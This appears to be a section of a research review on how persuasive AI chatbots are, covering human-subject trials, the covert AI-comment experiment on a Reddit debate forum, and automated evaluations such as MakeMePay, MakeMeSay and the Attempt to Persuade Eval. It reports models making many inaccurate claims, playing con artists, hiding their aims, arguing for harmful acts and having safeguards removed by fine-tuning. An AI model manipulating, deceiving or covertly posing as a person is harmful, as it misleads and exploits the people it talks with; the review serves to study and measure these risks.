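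*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) also compared correctly tailored, falsely tailored and generic appeals, this time with real money. Participants read six short appeals for cancer charities, written by people or by GPT-4.5, and could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. Each tailored appeal was written for one of 24 profiles combining age group, sex, politics and religiosity. False tailoring used the opposite profile, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would see an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. The researchers report a penalty for false tailoring in their first experiment, with 658 people, and a gain from correct tailoring in their second, with 642. The results suggest that people differ somewhat in which appeals move them, but each participant saw all six appeals on one page, which may have made the differences between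 appeals more noticeable than in ordinary life, and very little money was at stake.

The findings also conflict partly because studies measure different outcomes. Most of the evidence from Matz and colleagues is ratings, and people can think an advertisement is good without wanting the product. In one sub-study, 320 people each saw a single iPhone advertisement. Those whose personality matched it rated it as more effective, but the match made almost no difference to what they said they would pay for the phone (0.04 standard deviations, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.19 to 0.27). An earlier sub-study, in which people saw several advertisements, had found an effect on price. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) similarly found, in samples of 440 and 804, that people rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when they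 matched their personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that targeted advertisements kept their advantage even when people saw a pop-up warning. Neither result establishes whether the advertisements change votes.

Researchers also disagree about what a persuader needs to know about the reader. Teeny and Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts where richer psychological information was needed. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that age, race and party strongly influence political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain such data. They agreed that better information or a different method might work. In their experiment, each extra fact about the reader added 0.13 points on average, which was indistinguishable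 from zero.

In 2023, before most of this work on language models, Tappin and colleagues tested existing political messages on people in advance and used machine learning to predict which message would work best on whom. This targeting beat other strategies, but the benefit varied a good deal between the two main policies they studied. According to MIT News, targeting on one attribute worked as well as targeting on several. If that holds more widely, a persuader may gain more from testing messages than from collecting detailed profiles.

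Finally, many of the studies are too small to tell a modest benefit from none. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on schools with 1,819. Generic messages, tailored messages and two kinds of conversation all moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and tailoring had no clear advantage. But the experiments could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more. A tailored message that was a third more persuasive than a generic one would have moved opinions only about one point further, a difference that could easily have gone undetected.

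The debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues had the same weakness. Some opponents received the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7) compared with human opponents who lacked it. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4 per cent of the pairs that were not tied. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

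The experiment can't establish that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. The researchers originally concluded that it did, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The proper test compares GPT-4 with and without personal information, and each version debated only 150 people. The corrected estimate is that the information raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7 per cent, with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6, which is consistent with no benefit or a large one.

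Together, the trials give little reason to think that tailoring a single message to a few demographic facts makes it much more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects from personalisation in larger experiments in 2025. These results are weaker evidence about a model that can draw on months of someone's private conversations, since none of the experiments described here gave a model that kind of access.

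### The susceptible tail

For some severe harms, the people who matter most may be the few whom almost any version of a message would move a long way. Suppose a conversation moves one person in a thousand by 60 points and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.06 points, which is too small for any ordinary experiment to detect. In the 2,200-person experiment described earlier, about 1,100 people would talk with the model, and there is a one in three chance that none of them would be susceptible. If one was, the researchers would see a single large change and couldn't tell whether the person had been persuaded or had misread a question.

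Even if researchers could recognise every extreme reaction and saw none among 1,100 people, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.7 in a thousand, at 95 per cent confidence. For a service with 100 million users, that rate would mean about 270,000 people with extreme reactions.

This calculation assumes that the participants are a random sample of the people who will use the model, but most experiments recruit from online panels and screen out some of those who join. Hackenburg and Margetts accepted only American adults whose first language was English, and dropped anyone who failed an attention check. Caffier and colleagues required a computer, which excluded people who had only a phone, and removed 67 of the 725 who finished because their ratings were suspiciously uniform. In the experiments on campaign advertisements, 42 per cent of those who started the survey did not finish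 it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for larger samples that extend beyond the Western, educated and relatively rich populations most studies rely on.

Each of these exclusions is reasonable, because careless answers add noise and can hide a real effect. But people who are confused, severely ill or in crisis are less likely to join a panel, pass its checks and finish the questions. They may also be easier to manipulate, although that probably depends on the kind of manipulation. If the most susceptible people make up one in a thousand users and screening removes nine in ten of them, they make up only about one in ten thousand participants. Adding more participants from the same panel makes the average more precise but still leaves most of these people out.

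Fraudsters can message everyone at little cost and then pursue longer conversations with the people who reply, so they don't need to predict who can be persuaded.

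## What experiments with human participants measure

Most estimates of how far AI can change people's minds come from online surveys in which participants rate their agreement with a statement, talk with a chatbot, then rate the statement again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest sets of these experiments, with 19 language models, 707 political issues and about 77,000 British adults. Other researchers follow similar steps, and problems at each step can distort the result.

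### Recruitment and the first rating

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Participants had to pass a short writing test, and the consent form told them they might talk with an AI model. People who take surveys regularly are used to reading instructions and typing answers, and anyone who dislikes chatbots can decline. Researchers now have to exclude participants who let an AI answer for them. In *Just the Facts*, a study of conspiracy beliefs, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used a test to block bots and a language model to flag answers that looked machine-written.

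The people included in the analysis can be a small part of those who started. In the first of two experiments by Costello and colleagues, the analysis covered 1,290 of the 3,988 people who entered the survey. About two-thirds of the others were excluded because they had not described a conspiracy theory that they believed. That rule is sensible for a study of believers, but it limits the result to believers who are willing to explain their theory in a paid survey.

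Participants then give their first rating. In the British experiments, they rated three statements about one issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. For the first set, the researchers chose ten issues on which public support was moderate, so that opinions could move in either direction. The results may therefore not carry over to questions on which nearly everyone already agrees.

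The first rating makes averages more precise, but asking for it can also affect the second. Someone who has just put a view in writing may defend it to seem consistent, or may realise while explaining it how little they know. Costello and colleagues checked for this by having some participants rate their belief before setting out their evidence, and the chatbot's effect was much the same.

### Random assignment and the control group

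A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a version of the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised which model people talked with, which persuasion strategy it used and whether it had information about them. Some participants read a single message instead of having a conversation, and a control group received no persuasion.

Experiments need a control group even when opinions look stable. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a trial of spoken conversations, the control group's first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.94. This shows that people's ratings stayed in roughly the same order, but the correlation would be just as high if everyone had moved up five points, so researchers still need to compare averages.

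The control group is especially important when researchers select people for holding a strong view. Costello and colleagues analysed only participants who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or more out of 100. Some of them will have felt unusually sure that day and would have given a lower rating the second time anyway (regression to the mean). In the second experiment, the control group talked with an AI about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Any fall in that group's belief shows how far belief would have fallen without the debunking.

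Researchers also have to decide what the control group should do. Chen, Kalla and Le, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave some control participants an unrelated video and others a blank page. (The blank page was partly an accident, because a campaign advertisement failed to load and the researchers moved the people assigned to it into the control group.) When the control group doesn't chat with an AI, the measured effect includes any effect of talking with an AI about any subject, such as interest or fatigue. *DeliberationBench* (2026) had its control group chat about travel. The study had a particular reason to do this, because half of its topics concerned AI chatbots, and any conversation with a chatbot might change what people think of them.

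### Attention, politeness and dropout

Participants in the British experiments could stop after two exchanges and still be paid. On average they continued for seven exchanges and nine minutes, so many of them were probably interested. But they had set the time aside for a paid task, which is not how most people come across a political message. They mostly read rather than wrote. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the typical participant typed 68 words and the chatbot wrote 614.

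Participants then give their second rating, usually straight away. Some may give the answer they think the researchers want. Random assignment doesn't remove this distortion, because participants can guess that answer from a chatbot that argues for a policy but not from one that discusses cats. Researchers therefore can't tell from the ratings whether people in the persuasion group were persuaded or just being polite.

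Costello and colleagues told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and its effect did not fall noticeably. This is somewhat reassuring, but knowing the aim could make some people more obliging and others more resistant, and the two reactions might cancel out. A better check is to ask participants to give time or money. In the later experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI also raised real donations to charity, which is hard to explain by politeness alone.

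Dropout can undo the benefit of random assignment. If people who find the chatbot irritating leave before the second rating, those who stay will seem more persuadable than the group as a whole. In the British experiments, between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants left after assignment, and the rate may have differed between versions. Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held. Losses this small could not have changed the average much. If 97 per cent of a group moved 10 points towards the chatbot's position and the missing 3 per cent had moved 20 points away from it, the true average shift would still be 9.1 points towards it.

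Dropout is a bigger danger when researchers contact people again weeks later. Suppose the persuasive effect lasts in full for half the participants and disappears for the other half. If the second half have lost interest in the subject and ignore the follow-up invitation, the researchers will find no fading.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The versions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. The researchers then looked at what made some versions more persuasive than others.

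Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13). This pattern was clearest among open models to which the researchers had given identical further training, and too weak to distinguish from zero among models that companies had further trained using their own methods. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024 that was thought to be the same size. The researchers estimated that achieving the same gain through size alone would take more than a hundred times the computation.

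The difference between the two versions came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The researchers tried two methods of their own. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference. The other method used a reward model, a second model trained to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points for two open models, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones.

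With the reward model, a small open model improved from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with few resources might be able to build highly persuasive systems. That may be right, but the reward model was itself a modified version of GPT-4o, a large model, so the experiment doesn't establish what someone could do with the small model alone.

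A chatbot told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from research on human persuasion moved opinions by less than 8.3 points: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins with a long period of listening. Giving the chatbot information about the participant added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

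### Facts, and how many of them are true

The chatbots that persuaded best were usually those that made the most factual claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims could account for 44 per cent of the variation in effects between all the versions tested.

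This does not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because an instruction to use facts may also make a chatbot sound more confident or write more. Costello and colleagues have more direct evidence. They told one version of their chatbot to argue against the conspiracy theory without evidence or reasoning, and this was the only change that substantially weakened the effect. A version told to inform people rather than persuade them worked about as well as the original.

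Chen, Kalla and Le used the same fact-based instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues, but their results were less consistent. In their first experiment, the instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. The other three models gained 0.7 to 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Facts may be what persuades people, but telling a model to use them does not reliably make it more persuasive.

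Many of the models' claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of nearly 467,000 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, that share fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent when the model was told to use facts. This version was more persuasive than its predecessor but about 13 percentage points less accurate.

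The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason for the persuasion. One model persuaded people no better when the researchers told it to make up information, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Also, among versions that made the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive.

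The researchers also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the combination of model, training and instructions. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. The chatbots made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of them were inaccurate. Although the chatbots offered apparent evidence, it is hard to call this rational persuasion, because hardly anyone could check 22 claims during a short chat.

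### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues reported similar experiments around real elections in *Nature* in 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the chatbots raised support for their candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that they were more persuasive when they discussed policy rather than personality. The researchers instructed the chatbots to stay polite and factual, and most of their claims were accurate. However, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims in every country studied.

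People who initially supported the other side moved further. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). David Rand, one of the researchers, said that about one in ten people in those two countries changed how they would vote if the election were held that day.

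The largest shift was in a smaller experiment in Massachusetts, where 500 people talked with chatbots about whether to legalise psychedelic drugs, Scientific American reports. By late summer 2024, most Americans had firm opinions about Trump and Harris, but they had probably thought much less about psychedelics. If that explains the larger shift, a chatbot's effect depends heavily on how much people have already heard about the subject, and a developer could raise or lower a model's score by choosing the topic.

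These participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Voters who didn't know this might be less guarded with the same chatbot, or might ignore it.

### Conspiracy beliefs

A 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand did much to start this line of research. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 argue against it with evidence that addressed each person's reasons. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average. Many psychologists had assumed that such beliefs serve emotional or social needs and that evidence would hardly change them.

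The effects in the two original experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which is very large for a short conversation. Part of the reason may be that all the participants started in the upper half of the scale, so their first answers were close together. If researchers divide a change by this narrower spread, the effect comes out larger than the same change would in a mixed group.

*Just the Facts*, published in November 2026, repeats the experiment with 2,193 people and removes one possible cause at a time. The effect persisted when the researchers presented the chat as a debate, when they roughly halved the length of the AI's replies and when they changed how they measured belief. But most versions had only about 130 participants. The researchers had aimed for enough people to be fairly sure of detecting a change that halved the effect, so they could easily have missed one that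 reduced it by a quarter.

Experiments appear to conflict on whether warnings protect people from AI persuasion. In one on conspiracy beliefs, telling people about the AI's aim made no clear difference, but *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes trials in which a warning before the chat gave some protection. The conspiracy experiment could have missed a modest benefit. People may also react differently to a warning when the chatbot has strong evidence than when it is arguing for a political opinion.

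### How long the effects last

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some of their participants again after a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained among those who had talked with GPT-4o. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after a month, or roughly one point on the 100-point scale. More of the effect lasted in Coppock's flat-tax experiment, but Coppock followed up after only ten days.

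The 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories are the exception, since the drop in belief had not faded at all two months later. One possible reason is that people keep hearing arguments about taxes and candidates from all sides, whereas someone who has given up a conspiracy theory may not hear a new case for it. Another is that a specific factual rebuttal is easier to remember than a general case for a policy. A follow-up survey can't separate these explanations because it records what people believe, but not what they heard after the experiment.

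A follow-up survey a month later can't entirely rule out politeness, because some people will remember the study and repeat their last answer. But an effect that lasts a month is unlikely to be only a passing reaction to the conversation. It is less clear whether the effects of newer models last as long. Chen, Kalla and Le found large effects from models released in 2025, but they measured opinions immediately after the chat.

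### Conversation compared with a single message

AI can persuade people without a conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which short messages from older models changed attitudes to policies such as a carbon tax. To judge whether chatbots create a new risk, a developer therefore needs to know how much the conversation adds to the persuasive effect.

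Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, a difference of 2.9 points. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52 per cent, or 3.6 points. In the second conspiracy experiment, a single message had about 79 per cent of the effect of a conversation. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction. Their experiments were large enough to detect an advantage the size of the one Hackenburg and colleagues found, so small samples do not fully explain the disagreement.

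The content of the single message probably matters. In the conspiracy experiment, the AI's message responded to the participant's own account of the theory, so it kept much of what makes a conversation useful. Conversations can also contain more text. A chatbot that writes 600 words over several turns has room for about three times as much evidence as a 200-word message. When Hackenburg and colleagues later restricted an AI to the length and speed of human debaters, its effect fell by 4.2 points even though the conversations had as many turns as before. This suggests that much of the advantage of conversation comes from getting people to read more, and less from the exchange itself. To test this properly, researchers would have to give the conversation and single-message groups the same amount of text.

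Conversation's advantage could also disappear outside an experiment. If a conversation is about 1.5 times as persuasive as a message, a campaign would do better with messages if it could get more than 1.5 times as many people to read one as to hold a conversation. That seems likely for most audiences, because a 200-word message takes only about a minute to read.

### Why results differ so much between studies

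Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel tried to bring the early evidence together in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. They searched for studies up to May 2025 that compared AI with human persuaders, and found seven that met their standards, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates. On average, AI and humans were almost equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. (In the 2026 experiments with newer models, AI did better than expert humans.)

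The estimates behind that average differ considerably, and chance doesn't explain about 76 per cent of the variation between them. The model, the format (conversation or single message) and the subject made no significant difference when the researchers examined each one alone, but together they seemed to explain 82 per cent of the variation beyond chance. In the combined analysis, the estimates were much higher for conversations than for single messages.

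This result is weak evidence, partly because every comparison with a Claude model used conversation, while every comparison with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages. GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but the conversations were about politics and the messages about health. Since no type of model was tested in both formats on the same kind of subject, the analysis could separate the effects of model, format and subject only by assuming that they simply add together. It also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that they may have fitted their statistical model too closely to very few results.

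The studies measured different outcomes. One measured how often people gave the quiz answer the persuader recommended, several measured people's stated support for a policy, and another measured how effective people thought a message was. Pooling the results gives an average over whatever researchers happened to study, which is of little use for predicting how a particular model would affect a particular audience.

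Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments, because the procedure stays the same. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, the four models raised agreement by an average of 20.3 percentage points when they argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower college fees, and by 13.6 points when they argued against a higher minimum wage. On each issue, the gap between the best and worst model was about 4 points. The topic therefore made more difference than the model, although the models ranked similarly on both topics. A developer could use such an experiment to judge whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one, but not to put a single number on how persuasive it is.

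### Outside the survey

The experiments leave little doubt that a short conversation with a language model can change what people say they believe. Random assignment rules out most other explanations, and several teams have found effects in different countries and on different topics. But the participants had agreed to take part, and they paid attention. Vargiu and Nai point out that in ordinary life people can avoid a chatbot or stop listening, and they hear competing messages. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose a long, demanding political discussion with an AI.

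The source of the message also differs between experiments and the outside world. Participants usually meet a chatbot that appears neutral and belongs to a university study. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in three exchanges, and was less persuasive when people believed it was politically biased. A chatbot that openly worked for a party might face the same resistance, while one that hid its purpose might avoid it. Testing a chatbot with a hidden purpose would normally require deceiving participants.

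Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posed as ordinary users. Some claimed personal histories relevant to the argument, including one that posed as a rape survivor and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

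The experiment was realistic in several ways. Nobody was paid to read the comments, other users were arguing at the same time, and people did not know that they were in an experiment. The forum's users also publicly credit comments that change their view, which provides a ready measure of success. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI's comments earned this credit several times as often as human comments usually do. But that comparison was not randomised, since human users choose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. People who post there have also asked others to change their mind, so this audience was unusually open to persuasion.

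The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments and had experimented on people without asking for their consent. Some of those people had discussed painful subjects with an AI persona whose experiences were invented. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it and that the public needed to know how persuasive AI could be in practice. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

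## Automated persuasion tests and why their rankings disagree

Testing persuasion on people can take thousands of paid volunteers, and a developer would have to repeat the work for every new model. Some topics are also too dangerous to test on volunteers, as Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) point out in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*. A chatbot that tried to talk people into joining a terrorist group might succeed. Automated tests avoid both problems because language models play every role. Kowal and colleagues' test covers 600 topics and takes about ten minutes to run on a commercial model.

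Because these tests are cheap, researchers can also run several on the same models and compare the results. In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues did this with nine published tests and found only weak agreement about which models were most persuasive.

### Conversations with a simulated persuadee

Most automated tests measure success without people by having a second language model, called a simulated persuadee, play the person being persuaded. OpenAI created two of the best known, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, and has used such tests to help grade its models' persuasion risk. The rules given here are from the versions that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, which may differ from OpenAI's in details such as the number of turns.

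In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist. The simulated persuadee has $100 and can give away any part of it by typing a payment tag. The two talk for up to ten turns, and the game ends early if the persuadee donates or withdraws. The score is the average donation over 250 games, so a model that gets $50 from one target in five scores the same as one that gets $10 from every target.

In MakeMeSay, the tested model receives a secret codeword and must get the persuadee to say it first. If the word were "umbrella", the model might ask what to pack for a rainy holiday. After 15 rounds, the persuadee must guess the codeword. The tested model wins if the persuadee has said the word and fails to identify it. Its score is the share of 50 games it wins. The game measures how well a model can steer a conversation while hiding its purpose. A manipulator could use that skill, but the persuadee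 doesn't have to believe anything new or give anything up for the model to win.

Other tests copy the human experiments more closely. The simulated persuadee rates an opinion, talks with the tested model and then rates the opinion again.

### Scores for written arguments

In some tests, no person or model is being persuaded. In one that Dementaviciute and colleagues call Rationale, the tested model explains why a speaker should use a particular argument, and a judge model compares the explanation with one by GPT-4. In another, Rewrite Text, the tested model tries to make a human-written text more persuasive. A small model, trained on people's judgements about which of two texts was more persuasive, then scores the result.

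Researchers can check these scores against people fairly easily. The judge model in Rationale agreed with human raters on 77 per cent of 211 comparisons. But the raters judged only how persuasive a text seemed, and the experiments on personalised advertising found that people can rate a message highly without changing what they would do.

### Tests that count attempts

The Attempt to Persuade Eval, by Kowal and colleagues, counts only attempts to persuade, so it doesn't need to simulate a change of mind. The simulated persuadee starts out rating their belief in a claim at 20 or less out of 100, and the tested model argues for the claim over three rounds. An evaluator model labels each message as an attempt or not, and another model identifies refusals. Kowal and colleagues argue that failed attempts matter too, because a message that fails with one person could still work on someone more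 vulnerable.

The topics range from harmless opinions, such as cake being better than pie, to kidnapping for ransom. Every model was willing to argue for the harmless ones. On 100 plainly harmful topics, GPT-4o tried to persuade 59 times. When the researchers asked it for direct help with the same acts, such as planning a mass murder, it refused every time. Its safeguards evidently worked much better against requests to help with violence than against requests to urge someone else to commit it.

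The evaluator model agreed with the majority verdict of three human labellers on 84 per cent of sampled messages. GPT-4o's attempt rate on the harmful topics varied only from 56 to 65 per cent when five different evaluators scored the same conversations. But when the researchers told models to persuade at one of 100 levels of intensity, the evaluator identified the level barely more often than it would have by guessing.

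A model's willingness can also change quickly. Kowal and colleagues report that after they told Google about their findings, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, its refusal rate on the harmful topics fell from between 9 and 39 per cent, depending on the type of harm, to 2 per cent or less.

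### How far nine tests agree

Dementaviciute and colleagues ran their nine tests on the same 15 models, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Every test that needed a simulated persuadee used GPT-4.1 mini, and every test that needed a judge used GPT-4o. The last column of the table shows how closely each test's ranking of the models matched a ranking by general ability.

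| Test | Type | What the tested model does | Score | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Rational | Argues for a social or political opinion | Change in the persuadee's rating | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Rational | Explains the choice of an argument | Wins against GPT-4's explanation | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Rational | Encourages someone to eat less meat | Change in stated intention | 0.63 |
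| Rewrite Text | Rational | Makes a text more persuasive | Rating by a trained scorer | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Rational | Talks a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | Rating by a judge model | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Manipulative | Gets the persuadee to say a codeword | Share of games won | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Manipulative | Plays a con artist | Average donation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Manipulative | Writes in support of a false answer | Share of false answers | −0.57 |
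| Mislead Debate | Manipulative | Defends a wrong answer against two other models | Shift towards the wrong answer | Left out as unreliable |

The tests use different units, such as dollars and points on a scale, so the researchers compared how each test ranked the models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones.

Suppose one test ranks four models A, B, C, D, and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Each model moves by one place, so the sum of the squared rank differences, S, is 4. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models, so here it is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. If the second order were B, D, A, C, S would be 10 and the correlation would be 0.

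The average correlation between pairs of the eight reliable tests was 0.25. At that level, two tests typically rank a pair of models in the same order about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

The limited agreement between tests came mainly from the weaker models. Among the ten open models that the researchers ran themselves, the average correlation between tests was 0.35, and most tests put the smallest models near the bottom. Among the five frontier models (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5), it was 0.00. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from −0.16 to 0.19, allows for chance in the choice of questions and games but not in the choice of models, so five other frontier models might have given a higher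 figure. Still, the tests did not rank these five consistently, and frontier models are the kind developers most need to assess.

### Why chance is not the explanation

A test with too few questions would rank the same models differently each time, so two such tests could not agree. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked for this by randomly splitting each test's questions in half and comparing the results. For eight of the tests, this reliability was between 0.82 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Mislead Debate reached only 0.74, so they left it out of most of the analysis.

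Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities estimates how well the tests would agree without noise. This correction raised the average correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29, whereas researchers often expect about 0.7 between two measures of the same thing. The choice of models adds more uncertainty, with an interval for the average from 0.00 to 0.50, but even the top of that interval is well below 0.7. The tests also shared a persuadee and judge, which should have made them agree more, if anything.

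Even a reliable test can produce rankings that depend heavily on its design. Reduce Meat used two simulated people, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the rankings they produced had a correlation of −0.30. A developer who had tested only one of them could have reached a very different conclusion about which models were persuasive. Mislead Debate limited the length of each message, and removing the limit produced a ranking that had a correlation of only 0.21 with the original.

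### Refusals and corrections

Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Most published studies of these tests don't mention refusals, so Dementaviciute and colleagues had to decide how to score them, and they gave each one a zero. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B refused almost every game of MakeMePay. Their low scores don't show whether they could have won the games they refused. When the researchers excluded refusals and empty replies, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

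That adjustment misses models that decline without saying so. In the False Claim test, the tested model writes a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false answer, and the persuadee reads it and then answers the question. Each model wrote 1,320 paragraphs, using 11 strategies on each of 120 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected false claims in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. Counting both refusals and corrections, LG's EXAONE 4.0.1 declined least often, at 12 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.1 most often, at 84 per cent. Models that declined more often tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.81.

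When GPT-5.6 Sol did support the false claim, the persuadee gave the false answer 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the median model. Assuming the persuadee never gives the false answer when a model corrects the claim instead, a model that supports the false claim 36 per cent of the time and succeeds in 91 per cent of those cases scores about 33 per cent overall. A model that supports it 88 per cent of the time and succeeds in 63 per cent of those cases scores about 55 per cent, although it is worse at persuading when it tries.

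The 91 per cent may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because the model in effect chose which claims it was scored on. If it corrected the most obvious falsehoods and supported the more believable ones, it had an easier task than a model that argued for every claim. A fairer comparison would use only claims that every model had supported. Still, counting only paragraphs that supported the claim changed the ranking a great deal and raised False Claim's average correlation with the other tests from −0.26 to 0.38.

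### General ability

A model that can't follow instructions or stay on topic will do badly at almost any test, so two persuasion tests might agree only because both measure general ability. To check, Dementaviciute and colleagues tested every model on knowledge and reasoning, tested it separately on following instructions, and averaged the results.

Four of the five rational persuasion tests clearly correlated with this measure of general ability. The fifth, Benign Request, had a weaker correlation that could be due to chance. Subjective Opinion correlated more strongly with general ability than with any other persuasion test, so a developer who already knew a model's general ability would learn little about persuasion in particular from its Subjective Opinion score.

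Of the three reliable manipulation tests, MakeMeSay was the only one on which more capable models generally scored higher. MakeMePay scores were unrelated to general ability, and on False Claim the more capable models scored worse because they declined more often. The rational persuasion tests had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, compared with 0.03 among the manipulation tests. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational tests and in the bottom two on all three manipulation tests.

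After the researchers removed the part of each ranking that general ability could predict, the average correlation between the eight tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15. Some pairs changed much more. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to almost exactly zero, so their rankings may have been similar because both reflected general ability rather than persuasion.

The division between rational persuasion and manipulation is plausible but far from certain. The researchers tried 18 ways of grouping the eight tests, and none could be distinguished from chance after they corrected for the number of groupings tried.

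### Manipulation in different tasks

Even when models don't refuse, their behavior might also vary between manipulative tasks. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models on 13,590 scenarios across six settings. In one setting, a model selling a product answered a buyer's questions, and a program checked the answers against the product's real specifications. In another, two copies of a model divided 100 tokens according to how much each said it valued them, so each could gain by exaggerating.

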